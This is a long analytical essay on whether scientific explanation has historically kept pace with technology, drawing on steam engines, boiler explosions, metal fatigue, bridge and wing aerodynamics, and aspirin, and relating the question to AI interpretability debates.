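# Does understanding keep pace with technology? Historical evidence and its bearing on AI interpretability

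## What would it mean for understanding to keep pace?

People often put a technology to use before anyone can explain why it works. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines, and doctors today prescribe some drugs without anyone knowing how they act on the body. AI is a recent example. Companies make an AI model by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs are good. Engineers don't choose those numbers and can't look up the reason for a given answer. Interpretability research tries to find such reasons by examining the model's internal computation. People disagree about whether it can do so before models become far more capable. Both sides argue from history, but they also disagree about what happened.

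In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, called developers' ignorance of their own systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He argued that an ordinary program does what a programmer wrote it to do, but when a generative model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose the words it did or why it sometimes makes mistakes. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, made the stronger claim that leading companies had never before set up whole divisions to understand what they had made. That claim is doubtful, since drug companies have long employed pharmacologists to find out how their own products work.

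More than seven years before Amodei's essay, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said something close to the opposite. He was replying to Ali Rahimi of Google, who had said in an award talk at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference that "machine learning has become alchemy". The philosophers Cappelen and Dever quote the talk at length in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) and agree with it. Rahimi credited the alchemists with inventing metallurgy, dyes and modern glass-making. But they also expected to turn base metals into gold, he said, and chemists and physicists later had to throw out most of their theories. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that govern health care.

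LeCun replied the next day (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. "The engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding," he wrote, and he gave five examples: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He attributed this to theorists' tendency, when left to themselves, to study simple things and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. By his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge, although the networks worked in practice.

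Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about less than their tone suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017), writing for himself and Rahimi, asked for more controlled experiments and said they didn't want to slow invention down. LeCun called understanding a good thing and told Rahimi to work on the theory. They disagreed about whether a field that gets ahead of its theory has gone wrong or is just young.

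### Knowing how and knowing why

Operational knowledge means knowing how to build, use or repair a system without knowing why it works. Explanatory understanding means knowing the mechanism behind a system's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar distinction between prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and drawings, and propositional knowledge, which explains why the recipes work. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's background paper on the economics award Mokyr received that year, sets out this distinction. It also describes Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands. Semmelweis had the recipe but could not point to bacteria as the explanation, which might have persuaded his colleagues sooner.

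Recht's example from deep learning is batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. He and Rahimi admitted they did not understand it, but said it worked amazingly well.

People can test a technology successfully many times without understanding why it works. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but these show only that 120 entries are correct, and the next one may be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a short theory of how it multiplies any pair of numbers, and each test checks that theory.

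Still, the border between how and why is blurred. Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, calls the knowledge of nature that makes a technique possible its "epistemic base". At its narrowest, people know only that the technique works. The base can widen indefinitely, since nobody will ever know everything. People with a narrow base struggle to improve a technique or to adapt it when circumstances change.

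### All boilers and this boiler

Thermodynamics explains how steam does work in any engine and sets an upper limit on how much work it can do. It doesn't explain why a particular boiler burst in a particular mill. To work that out, an inspector needs to know how thick the plate was, what condition the rivets were in, how the safety valve was set and what the stoker did that morning. The inspector can find all this out without any theory of heat.

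Deep learning has the same two levels. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares a general theory of how networks learn to physics, and the study of mechanisms inside a trained model to biology. The general theory is meant to predict coarse quantities, such as how performance improves as models grow, but the paper concedes that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), a report for the journal Science, also separated the two levels, distinguishing Rahimi's complaint from the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions.

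This partly reconciles Amodei with LeCun. Every item on LeCun's list pairs a class of devices with a general science. Amodei wants to know why a particular model prefers one word to another, and he grants in a footnote to his essay that people understand many things, such as economies and snowflakes, "at the level of principles but not in detail". LeCun may be right that theory usually arrives late, and AI developers may still know unusually little about the individual models they sell.

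But LeCun's precedents are reassuring only about the general theory. Researchers could complete a science of training and still find each individual model as opaque as before. They don't have that science yet. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about developing one, but more than eight years after Rahimi's talk they wrote that the training and application of large models "remains more alchemy than science". A critic named Gilbert, whom VentureBeat quoted, also objected to the comparison itself, because engineers like those who developed the telescope and steam engine built on natural science. The Nobel paper partly supports him, since it credits improvements in the steam engine to contemporary insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums, which engineers could use before they had thermodynamics.

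Amodei's claim that our lack of understanding of AI is "unprecedented" is too strong as it stands. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that the mechanism is unknown, and regulators approved it anyway. AI does seem new in that its makers don't understand the manufactured object itself, even though they can read every number in it. A chemist knows a drug's structure down to the atom but lacks knowledge of the body it enters.

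Worden takes a harder line than Amodei. "Engineers have always understood the devices they make," he writes, and with neural networks this has stopped being true. LeCun's list seems to plainly contradict the quoted claim, but by understanding Worden means only a theory that predicts a device's output from its input. His example is the steam locomotive. It runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so the people judging its safety need not think about streets, fields or beaches. They could know that much without any thermodynamics. Worden argues that nobody can ever have such a theory of a large neural network, because it would be a catalogue of billions of connection weights. This conclusion is too hasty, because physicists predict the pressure of a gas very well even though they cannot list the positions of its molecules. Researchers are trying to find out whether a similarly compact theory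 exists for a trained model.

### Four measures

A hypothetical company sells a water purifier widely from year 0. The purifier works, but nobody knows why. In year 12 the company switches to a cheaper valve, which sticks in hard frost. In year 15 a purifier bursts in a hospital, and by year 17 investigators have found the valve's fault and convinced the industry that it caused the burst. In year 30 chemists establish how the purification itself works.

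| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | The purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation lag | First wide use of the technology | An accepted account of its mechanism | 30 years (0 to 30) |
| Reconstruction lag | A failure | An accepted account of what caused it | 2 years (15 to 17) |
| Detection lag | The introduction of a flaw | The flaw's discovery | 5 years (12 to 17) |

Investigators explained the burst 13 years before anyone explained the purifier, so a short reconstruction lag doesn't show that a theory is near. The valve had been in service for three years before it did any visible harm, and only the detection lag includes that time.

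The remaining measure is coverage, the share of a system, or of a class of systems, that people have explained at a given time. Suppose that in year 20 customers are using 10 models of the company's purifier, and its engineers can predict how 6 of them will behave in untested conditions. Coverage is 60%. Between years 20 and 30, the chemists find the mechanism and the number of models whose behavior the engineers can predict rises to 12, but the number in use rises to 40, so coverage falls to 30%.

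If E is the number of models that engineers have explained and N is the number in use, coverage is E/N, which rises only while E grows by a larger percentage than N. Here E grew by about 7% a year and N by about 15%. Counting models is a crude measure, because engineers have to keep up with deployed complexity, meaning the number of parts and interactions in the systems in use and how fast they change. Speed of change matters separately from size. Even if nobody forgets anything, coverage falls when the company replaces a model its engineers had mastered with one they have not.

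"Keeping pace" can therefore mean that lags get shorter or that coverage holds steady, and a technology can meet one standard without meeting the other. A regulator, an engineer or the developer has to permit, monitor, correct or stop the purifier from year 0, without waiting for either.

### Intellectual debt

Before year 30, the purifier's users are in what Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, calls intellectual debt. They rely on an answer that works and put off explaining why. His main example is the drug industry, where researchers test substances on mice, take the promising ones through human trials and may never learn how they work. Sometimes the explanation comes quickly, sometimes it takes about a century, as with aspirin, and sometimes it never comes.

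Zittrain adapted the idea of intellectual debt from technical debt, programmers' term for the long-term problems that hasty fixes create. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or check their balances. A bank in that position can have someone untangle the code, though at great expense. With intellectual debt, there may be nobody to call, because nobody has the explanation. Zittrain accepts some intellectual debt, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries that machine learning extends this way of working from the drug industry to almost every field at once.

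Zittrain has three worries about this, one of which is unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a toy turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle from every angle. Without a theory of how the classifier works, its owners cannot tell which other inputs will fool it. Zittrain adds that a system with a proper notion of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool. He may be right, but that is a point about how the classifier works rather than how well people understand it, since an engineer could fully understand a classifier that is still easy to fool.

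Another worry is what happens when unexplained systems interact. Zittrain gives the example of two Amazon booksellers who priced a biology textbook automatically, one at 99.83% of its rival's price and the other at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%. Starting from $100, the price would pass $1.7 million after about 41 rounds, which is roughly the price at which a biologist found the book. Both rules were simple, though, and each seller presumably understood its own, so this kind of debt can build up between systems even when each owner understands their own system.

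Zittrain's last worry is that science will drift from seeking explanations to producing answers. Companies hold much of the data and can be content with predictions that sell. Funders and journals may then reward large data sets over ideas, and academics who might have developed theories may produce more answers instead. This worry is the hardest of the three to test, and his evidence is mostly testimony, such as a protein-folding researcher's complaint that conceptual papers bring little prestige.

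His remedy is a balance sheet that records where society relies on unexplained answers and how much depends on each. A model that invents pizza toppings can stay unexplained, but one that makes health predictions should go near the top of the list. To make such a record possible, he suggests that once a hidden data set or algorithm reaches a certain level of public use, its owner should place a copy in escrow or with academics, who could then direct research to the most precarious debts. The financial metaphor is strained here because a borrower knows the sum owed, but no one knows how much harm a missing explanation will do until conditions change and the answer stops working. The balance sheet could therefore list places and stakes, and perhaps coverage, but not totals.

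### The trouble with famous cases

LeCun's five examples all end in a theory because nobody could say that the steam engine, for instance, preceded thermodynamics until thermodynamics existed. His list therefore could not include a technology whose theory never came. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) extends his argument to claim that practice may permanently outpace theory in complex systems. Its historical examples include Watt's engine and Edison's light-bulb filaments, but physicists later explained both, so these examples cannot show that the gap may be permanent.

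Fame biases the sample in another direction. Aspirin is a favourite example because it took so long to explain. There may be thousands of makers who understood their product fairly well from the start, but people don't tell stories about them. A collection of well-known puzzles will therefore overstate both how often people have worked without understanding and how reliably somebody eventually found the explanation.

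Measuring the lag also means accounting for technologies that are still unexplained. Suppose that researchers study ten inventions and find that six were explained after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, while the other four remain unexplained after 80. The median lag is 35 years for the six explained cases but 55 for all ten, and the average for all ten is unknown but at least 53. Statisticians call the unexplained cases censored, and leaving them out makes the wait look shorter. It can also create a false trend. A technology that reached the market in 2006 cannot yet have a finished lag of more than twenty years, so the finished cases, arranged by date, will show explanation speeding up whether or not it has. Data on detection lags have the same defect, because they omit flaws that nobody has found.

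The main difficulty is deciding when a technology counts as understood. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, a mortgage applicant whom a neural network gives a credit score of 550. Her bank shows her the whole network, ten layers of 128 neurons with about 150,000 connections, then its training history, then every step of the arithmetic in her own case. She still does not know why she got 550. The bank's engineers might say they had explained the system completely, while Lucie would say they had not begun to explain it. Specialists have no agreed rule for settling this, and Simon and colleagues note that researchers who study the mechanisms inside neural networks do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Two historians could agree on every fact about a technology and still date its explanation decades apart, if one considers it explained when people can name the working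 parts and the other waits until they can predict what the parts will do in new conditions.

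## Did theory catch up with engines, bridges and aircraft?

The steam engine is LeCun's strongest example. A 2021 Quanta Magazine column that took his side called the laws of thermodynamics perhaps the best case of theory growing out of tinkering. Radio and the telescope are weaker examples. Radio engineers had the physics first. *Building on What We Have Learned* (Shapere, 1998) cites Hertz's detection of radio waves, which Maxwell's theory had predicted, as a discovery that led to a technology. Theory follows radio in LeCun's list only because he pairs radio with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. For the telescope, theory followed within a few years. Dutch spectacle-makers had the instrument by 1608, and Johannes Kepler published an account of how its lenses form an image in 1611.

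### From Newcomen to Clausius

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had a working engine by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a near-vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston pulled up a pump rod in the mine.

Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, argues that nobody could have built Newcomen's steam engine without the new physics of the 1600s. Philosophers had argued from first principles about whether empty space could exist. Galileo, who learned that suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres, believed that experiments should settle the question. His disciples filled tubes with mercury and concluded that the weight of the air held the mercury up. Later Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would use gunpowder to create a void in a cylinder,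 and his assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam. Papin's design didn't work in practice until Newcomen added a separate boiler and automatic valves.

Cohen is right to object that some of the science came before the engine. But the physics of the vacuum explained only what pushed the piston. A mine owner could not use it to work out how much pumping to expect from a ton of coal, which thermodynamics eventually made possible. Cohen also found that the new science changed almost nothing else in the workshops of the 1600s. He surveyed about a dozen crafts that mathematicians had tried to improve, and the craftsmen saw no reason to change their usual methods in any of them.

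John Smeaton then improved the engine by varying one part at a time while holding the others constant. He doubled the share of the fuel's energy that it turned into work, from about 0.5% to 1%. James Watt, who was repairing a model engine at Glasgow University, wondered where the rest of the heat went. The cold jet chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt's solution, which he patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He did his own experiments and had some science to draw on, because Glasgow then led the world in the study of heat. But he had no way to calculate the highest efficiency any engine could reach.

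Cornish engineers made larger gains with less theory. Cornish mines burned expensive coal shipped from Wales, so from 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly bulletin, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed each engine's design and its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Engineers compared the published figures, copied the best designs and made small changes to them. The duty of the best engines rose from about 40 million in the 1810s to more than 80 million by the late 1820s, mainly because engineers used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes the technology as "much ahead of scientific understanding".

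The accepted theory of heat was a hindrance. Physicists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used that theory to set an upper limit of 44 million on any engine's duty, and concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated. Manufacturers elsewhere in Britain largely kept to Watt's low-pressure engines until the late 1840s. Many had good reason to, because their coal was cheap, but Nuvolari thinks the lack of an explanation also made the Cornish results harder to believe.

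A better theory was already in print. Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, had published a short book in 1824 that Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, describes as a very general theory of the efficiency of heat engines. Carnot argued that an engine does work only when heat passes from something hot to something cold, and that the two temperatures set a limit no design can beat, whether it uses steam or air. In the form physicists later gave it, the limit is

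maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C (373 and 313 kelvin) allow at most 16%. At 140°C, roughly the temperature of steam at 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, the limit rises to 24%. So the formula accounts for a good part of what the Cornish engineers had found by comparing engines.

According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, Carnot's book had virtually no impact until Émile Clapeyron praised it in 1834, and APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) adds that it did not lead to better engines in the short term. The book also contained a serious mistake. Carnot believed in caloric, so he thought all the heat that entered an engine came out again at the cold end, as water does from a waterwheel. In the 1840s experimenters showed that heat and work convert into each other. *W. J. M. Rankine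 and the Rise of Thermodynamics* describes how this left William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, puzzled about how Carnot's conclusions could still be true. Rudolf Clausius solved the problem in 1850, narrowly ahead of Thomson, by dropping the assumption that heat is conserved and keeping the limit on efficiency.

### Do techniques without theory stop improving?

By 1850 people had used steam engines for 138 years and made them many times more efficient. Mokyr argues, however, that techniques stop improving when they have a narrow epistemic base, meaning that people know little about why they work. He says most techniques before the nineteenth century were like this. People found a recipe that worked and refined it for a while, but then progress petered out because nobody knew which changes were worth trying or why a failed attempt had failed. In his view, the Industrial Revolution lasted because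 this knowledge grew along with the techniques.

The Cornish engine gives his claim some support. Its duty rose quickly from 1811 until about 1846, when, Nuvolari reports, engineers reached diminishing returns. After 1850, people with a theory could move beyond the Cornish design. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's reasoning in the 1890s, and by 1897 he had an engine that converted about 26% of its fuel's energy into work.

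But 35 years is a long time to keep improving without a theory, and even a design that engineers understand completely eventually runs out of easy gains. Mokyr's claim is also hard to refute, because he counts practical regularities as part of the base. A skeptic could cite the bulletin as a substitute for theory, and Mokyr could reply that it widened the base. The safer conclusion is that systematic measurement can keep a technique improving for decades, and that theory helps most when engineers want to try something unlike what they already have.

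### Keeping boilers from bursting

More efficient engines used higher pressures, and boilers burst. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports two counts of American deaths in boiler explosions. A steamboat captain counted 2,563 between 1818 and 1848, and a modern recount found 2,221 for roughly the same years.

Engineers had many theories about why boilers exploded. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others blamed electricity, or cold water flashing into steam on red-hot iron. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how a team under Alexander Dallas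 Bache ran experiments between 1831 and 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team found that the water did not decompose, that a boiler could burst with no sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure.

Bache's team finished 14 years before Clausius published and needed none of his theory. But few people on the rivers learned what the team had found. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies, and steamboat engineers, some of whom had trained for three months, went on disagreeing about what caused boiler explosions. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of the study in a report with a print run of 10,000.

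Congress meanwhile passed two laws, the first in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who lived on a $5 fee from each boat's owner, but the law gave the inspectors no criteria to apply. The second law, passed in 1852, was much stricter. It required inspectors to license engineers and pilots, and to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water and pumping them to one and a half times their working pressure. It also required stamped boiler plate, a locked safety valve and an adequate supply of feed water. Compliance was still loose. Bernhardt found that inspectors were content if they could hold boats to 170 pounds per square inch, although he gives the legal limit as 150, and Langlois and colleagues give it as 110.

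Langlois and colleagues also estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers, so explosions can be compared with traffic. Their yearly figures add up as follows.

| Years | Explosions | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 29 | 0.7 | 40 |
| 1832–38 | 61 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 11.0 | 8 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 20.8 | 2 |

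So the rate fell by about four-fifths before the strict law took effect, and by nearly three-quarters afterwards. Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect of the 1838 law after allowing for the general trend. They then projected the pre-1852 trend forward. The actual rate averaged about 63% below that projection over 1853–60, although the gap had narrowed to about 42% by 1860.

This may give the 1852 act too little credit, because the projected rate falls quickly through the 1850s, while the table suggests that the actual fall had slowed by the late 1840s. But boat owners were adopting better equipment at about the same time. The most important was probably the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat, so the water level dropped and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Most explosions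 happened at or near docks. Nobody can cleanly separate the pump's effect from that of the law, which itself required a proper water supply.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their evidence is thin. The rate had roughly halved by the time Bache's team reported, few engineers saw the report for another decade, and the statistical model includes no measure of research. The 1849 reprint could have helped with the later drop. But most of the early improvement seems to have come from anonymous mechanics who made better joints, pumps and boiler heads, and most of the later improvement from a mix of equipment and inspection.

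The most scientific safety device of the period, the "safety guard" invented by Cadwallader Evans, failed. It drew on work by Bache and used an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. The Treasury Department had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. By Bernhardt's account, it apparently did not work well, and engineers resented a device that took control of the machinery from them. They had got rid of it by the early 1860s. Meanwhile, shrewder engineers had stopped looking for a special cause behind each explosion. They reasoned that a boiler bursts when the steam pressure exceeds the strength of the iron, so the remedy was stronger boilers and competent operators. The founders of the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which combined insurance with inspection, reached the same view in the 1850s, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*.

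Physicists had a complete theory of heat engines by 1880, but boilers on land kept exploding. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in 1881, lists 170 explosions and 259 deaths for 1880, based on Hartford's records. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the 1880 total at 159 explosions and counts more than 2,000 over the next decade. With about 100,000 boilers in service in 1890, that is very roughly one boiler in 500 each year. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted a short set of rules on pressure limits, plugs and rivets, and in 1914 ASME produced a national code for building boilers, which some manufacturers fought as state control of design. Thermodynamics was more than 60 years old by then, and gaps in it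 had not been the reason boilers were unsafe.

### Metal fatigue, twice

On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was returning to Paris from Versailles when an axle on the leading locomotive snapped. The carriages piled up and caught fire, and at least 50 people died, many of them locked in their compartments. The axle had carried the same load many times before. Many engineers thought vibration slowly turned tough, fibrous iron into brittle crystals. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer who later helped found thermodynamics, examined broken axles and in 1843 described small cracks that had started where the axles changed width and grown inwards. He recommended curved shoulders there instead of sharp corners.

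From the 1850s to 1870, the German railway engineer August Wöhler bent and twisted test axles thousands or millions of times and recorded when they broke. He found that a load far too small to break an axle when applied once can break it if repeated often enough, and that the range between the lowest and highest stress matters more than the highest stress. Below a certain range, his iron and steel samples seemed to last indefinitely. Engineers could therefore use his results to choose a safe stress without knowing what was happening inside the metal. James Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey explained much of what was happening in 1903, when they watched through a microscope as iron crystals slipped along narrow bands and the bands grew into cracks.

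Half a century later the problem recurred in the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. The Comet entered service in May 1952 and flew so high that its cabin had to be pressurised on every flight, which stretched the aluminium skin and then let it relax. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 after about 1,290 pressurised flights, and another near Naples in April after about 900. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators at Farnborough put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. In June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window.

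De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue and had tested for it, and their test cabin section survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. But they had earlier pumped that section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, and when the pressure was released, the surrounding skin squeezed those corners, so cracks there grew more slowly. The airliners in service had never had so severe an overload, so the test cabin was more resistant to fatigue than the ones the company sold. The engineers also underestimated the stress at the corners.

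General knowledge of fatigue was thus old and sound, and it helped investigators find the cause within a year, but the designers lacked knowledge of this particular fuselage. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 flight on which an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof to challenge the assumption that every failure involves an error somebody could in principle have foreseen. The Comet fits his view only partly. Nobody at the company saw that the overload had spoiled the test, but a fatigue test on a fresh section might well have revealed the fault before any passengers flew.

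### A wrong explanation that lasted

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its deck was unusually narrow and shallow, and that morning it began to twist back and forth about once every five seconds, until it broke apart. Physics teachers often showed a film of the collapse, and textbooks presented it as an example of resonance. According to this explanation, the wind pushed the bridge at regular intervals that matched its natural rhythm, as a parent pushes a child on a swing.

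K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan criticized the textbooks' explanation in a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Physics*. Air flowing past the deck does form regular whirls, or vortices, but at that wind speed they would have formed about once a second, five times as often as the deck twisted. A 1941 report to the federal government had already called vortex resonance an improbable cause. Billah and Scanlan argued that the bridge's own motion produced the force that drove it. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, and the altered airflow twisted it further.

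The two accounts have different equations. Let θ be the angle of twist, I the deck's resistance to being turned, c its damping (how quickly friction kills the motion) and k its stiffness. For resonance,

Iθ″ + cθ′ + kθ = F cos(Ωt),

where the force on the right has its own rhythm Ω and would act on a deck that stood still. For the self-driven motion, in simplified form,

Iθ″ + cθ′ + kθ = aθ′,

where a depends on the wind speed and the shape of the deck. Moving the right-hand side across leaves (c − a)θ′. In a light wind a is smaller than c and a twist dies away. Once a exceeds c, the damping is negative and the smallest twist grows until something limits it or breaks.

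An engineer who believed in resonance would try to move the bridge's natural rhythm away from that of the vortices, while one who accepted the second equation would reshape the deck to keep a below c in any likely wind. Bridge designers were mostly doing the right thing long before 1991. They tested models in wind tunnels, and the replacement bridge of 1950 had an open truss 33 feet deep in place of solid girders 8 feet deep. In 1971 Scanlan and John Tomko published a way to measure the self-driven forces on a model deck. The wrong explanation probably did little damage, because it persisted among people who taught the collapse and never had to build a bridge, but it shows that wide acceptance is poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

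### Wings

The order LeCun gives is roughly right for aeroplanes, but the gap was small. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, cites Walter Vincenti's history of how French builders in the early 1900s built various types of aircraft and tried them in the air, with little systematic research. The Wright brothers were more methodical. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than published tables had led them to expect, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. When they flew in December 1903, they had good measurements but no theory that could have predicted those measurements.

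By then Wilhelm Kutta in Germany had published a formula, in 1902, for the lift on a curved plate. He and Nikolai Joukowski, working separately, showed that lift depends on circulation, which measures how much faster the air moves over the wing than under it. Ludwig Prandtl extended this to real wings of limited span and published his theory in 1918 and 1919. Designers could then calculate how a wing's shape would affect its lift and part of its drag. Many British experts resisted the circulation theory until the mid-1920s, and Hermann Glauert's 1926 textbook roughly marks its acceptance in Britain. Air flowing over the top of a wing reaches the back edge before the air flowing below. The mistaken popular account that it speeds up in order to arrive at the same time outlived all of this work.

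### The lags

Several of these lags depend heavily on what counts as an explanation, so the table gives two end dates where both are defensible. The steamboat lag starts in 1816, when Langlois and colleagues' historical death estimates begin. The engine and aeroplane lags start at first successful use because nobody can date wide use exactly, so both are slightly too long.

| Case | Type of lag | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
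|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Explanation | 1608 | 1611 (Kepler) | 3 |
| Steam engine | Explanation | 1712 | 1824 (Carnot) or 1850 (Clausius) | 112 or 138 |
| Aeroplane wing | Explanation | 1903 | 1918 (Prandtl) or 1926 (British acceptance) | 15 or 23 |
| Steamboat boiler explosions | Reconstruction | 1816 | 1836 (Franklin Institute) or 1849 (wide circulation) | 20 or 33 |
| Railway axle fatigue | Reconstruction | 1842 | 1870 (Wöhler's rules) or 1903 (cracks under the microscope) | 28 or 61 |
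| Tacoma Narrows | Reconstruction | 1940 | 1971 (forces measured) or 1991 (textbooks corrected in print) | 31 or 51 |
| Comet | Reconstruction | January 1954 | February 1955 (inquiry report) | About 1 |
| Comet window corners | Detection | May 1952 | June 1954 (tank test) | About 2 |

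## How long has it taken to learn how medicines work?

Engineering offers only a handful of cases, most of them remembered because something broke or a theory became famous. Medicines make a better sample because regulators list every drug they approve, so researchers can count the unexplained ones. Pharmacologists also have a fairly definite goal, which is to find a drug's mechanism of action, the chain of biological events by which it produces its effect. The first link is usually the drug's target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug attaches to. Many disagreements about when a drug was understood arise because someone can know its target without knowing the rest of the chain.

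### Aspirin

In 1897 chemists at the German company Bayer made a stable form of acetylsalicylic acid, which Bayer named aspirin. Other chemists had made the compound in 1853 and 1859, according to *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, and people had used willow bark, which contains a related substance, since ancient times. *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's use in pregnancy, dates the first tablets to 1900. For the next 70 years people took aspirin for pain, fever and inflammation, but nobody could explain why one substance helped with all three.

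In 1971 John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, found a common cause for aspirin's effects. Ground-up guinea-pig lung makes prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that sensitise nerves to pain, promote inflammation and raise body temperature in a fever. When Vane added aspirin, the lung made much smaller amounts of them.

Other researchers filled in the steps. An injured cell releases a fatty acid, arachidonic acid, from its membrane. An enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, adds oxygen to it. Further enzymes turn the product into prostaglandins and into thromboxane, which makes blood platelets clump together. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts how, in the mid-1970s, Philip Majerus and his collaborators tagged the acetyl group of the aspirin molecule with radioactive hydrogen and found that it breaks off and bonds to COX. In 1995 Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and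 Michael Garavito used X-ray crystallography to show that the acetyl group sits in the narrow channel leading to the working part of the enzyme, so arachidonic acid can't get in.

Because the bond is permanent, one small dose of aspirin a day is enough to reduce clotting, even though the drug leaves the blood within hours. Platelets have no nucleus and can't replace the blocked enzyme, so the effect lasts for the platelet's whole life, which *Beyond COX-1* gives as ten days. In the 1940s a Californian doctor, Lawrence Craven, noticed that tonsillectomy patients bled more if they chewed aspirin gum, and he started giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks. Few cardiologists followed him until researchers had explained the effect on platelets and run proper trials.

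The lag from 1897 is 74 years to Vane's result in 1971 and 98 years to the crystal structure in 1995, the date Zittrain uses. (Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, so counting from first sale shortens both lags by two years.) Vane's date seems better if explaining a drug means being able to predict what it will do in new conditions. From 1971, pharmacologists could predict that other drugs that blocked prostaglandins would relieve pain and, because prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, would tend to cause ulcers. The 1995 structure mattered to chemists but changed little for doctors.

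Even so, the predictions had limits. When biochemists found a second cyclooxygenase, COX-2, in 1991, drug companies reasoned that blocking only that one would spare the stomach, and it mostly did. But one of the new drugs, rofecoxib, also raised the risk of heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. A few pharmacologists had inferred from the mechanism that this might happen.

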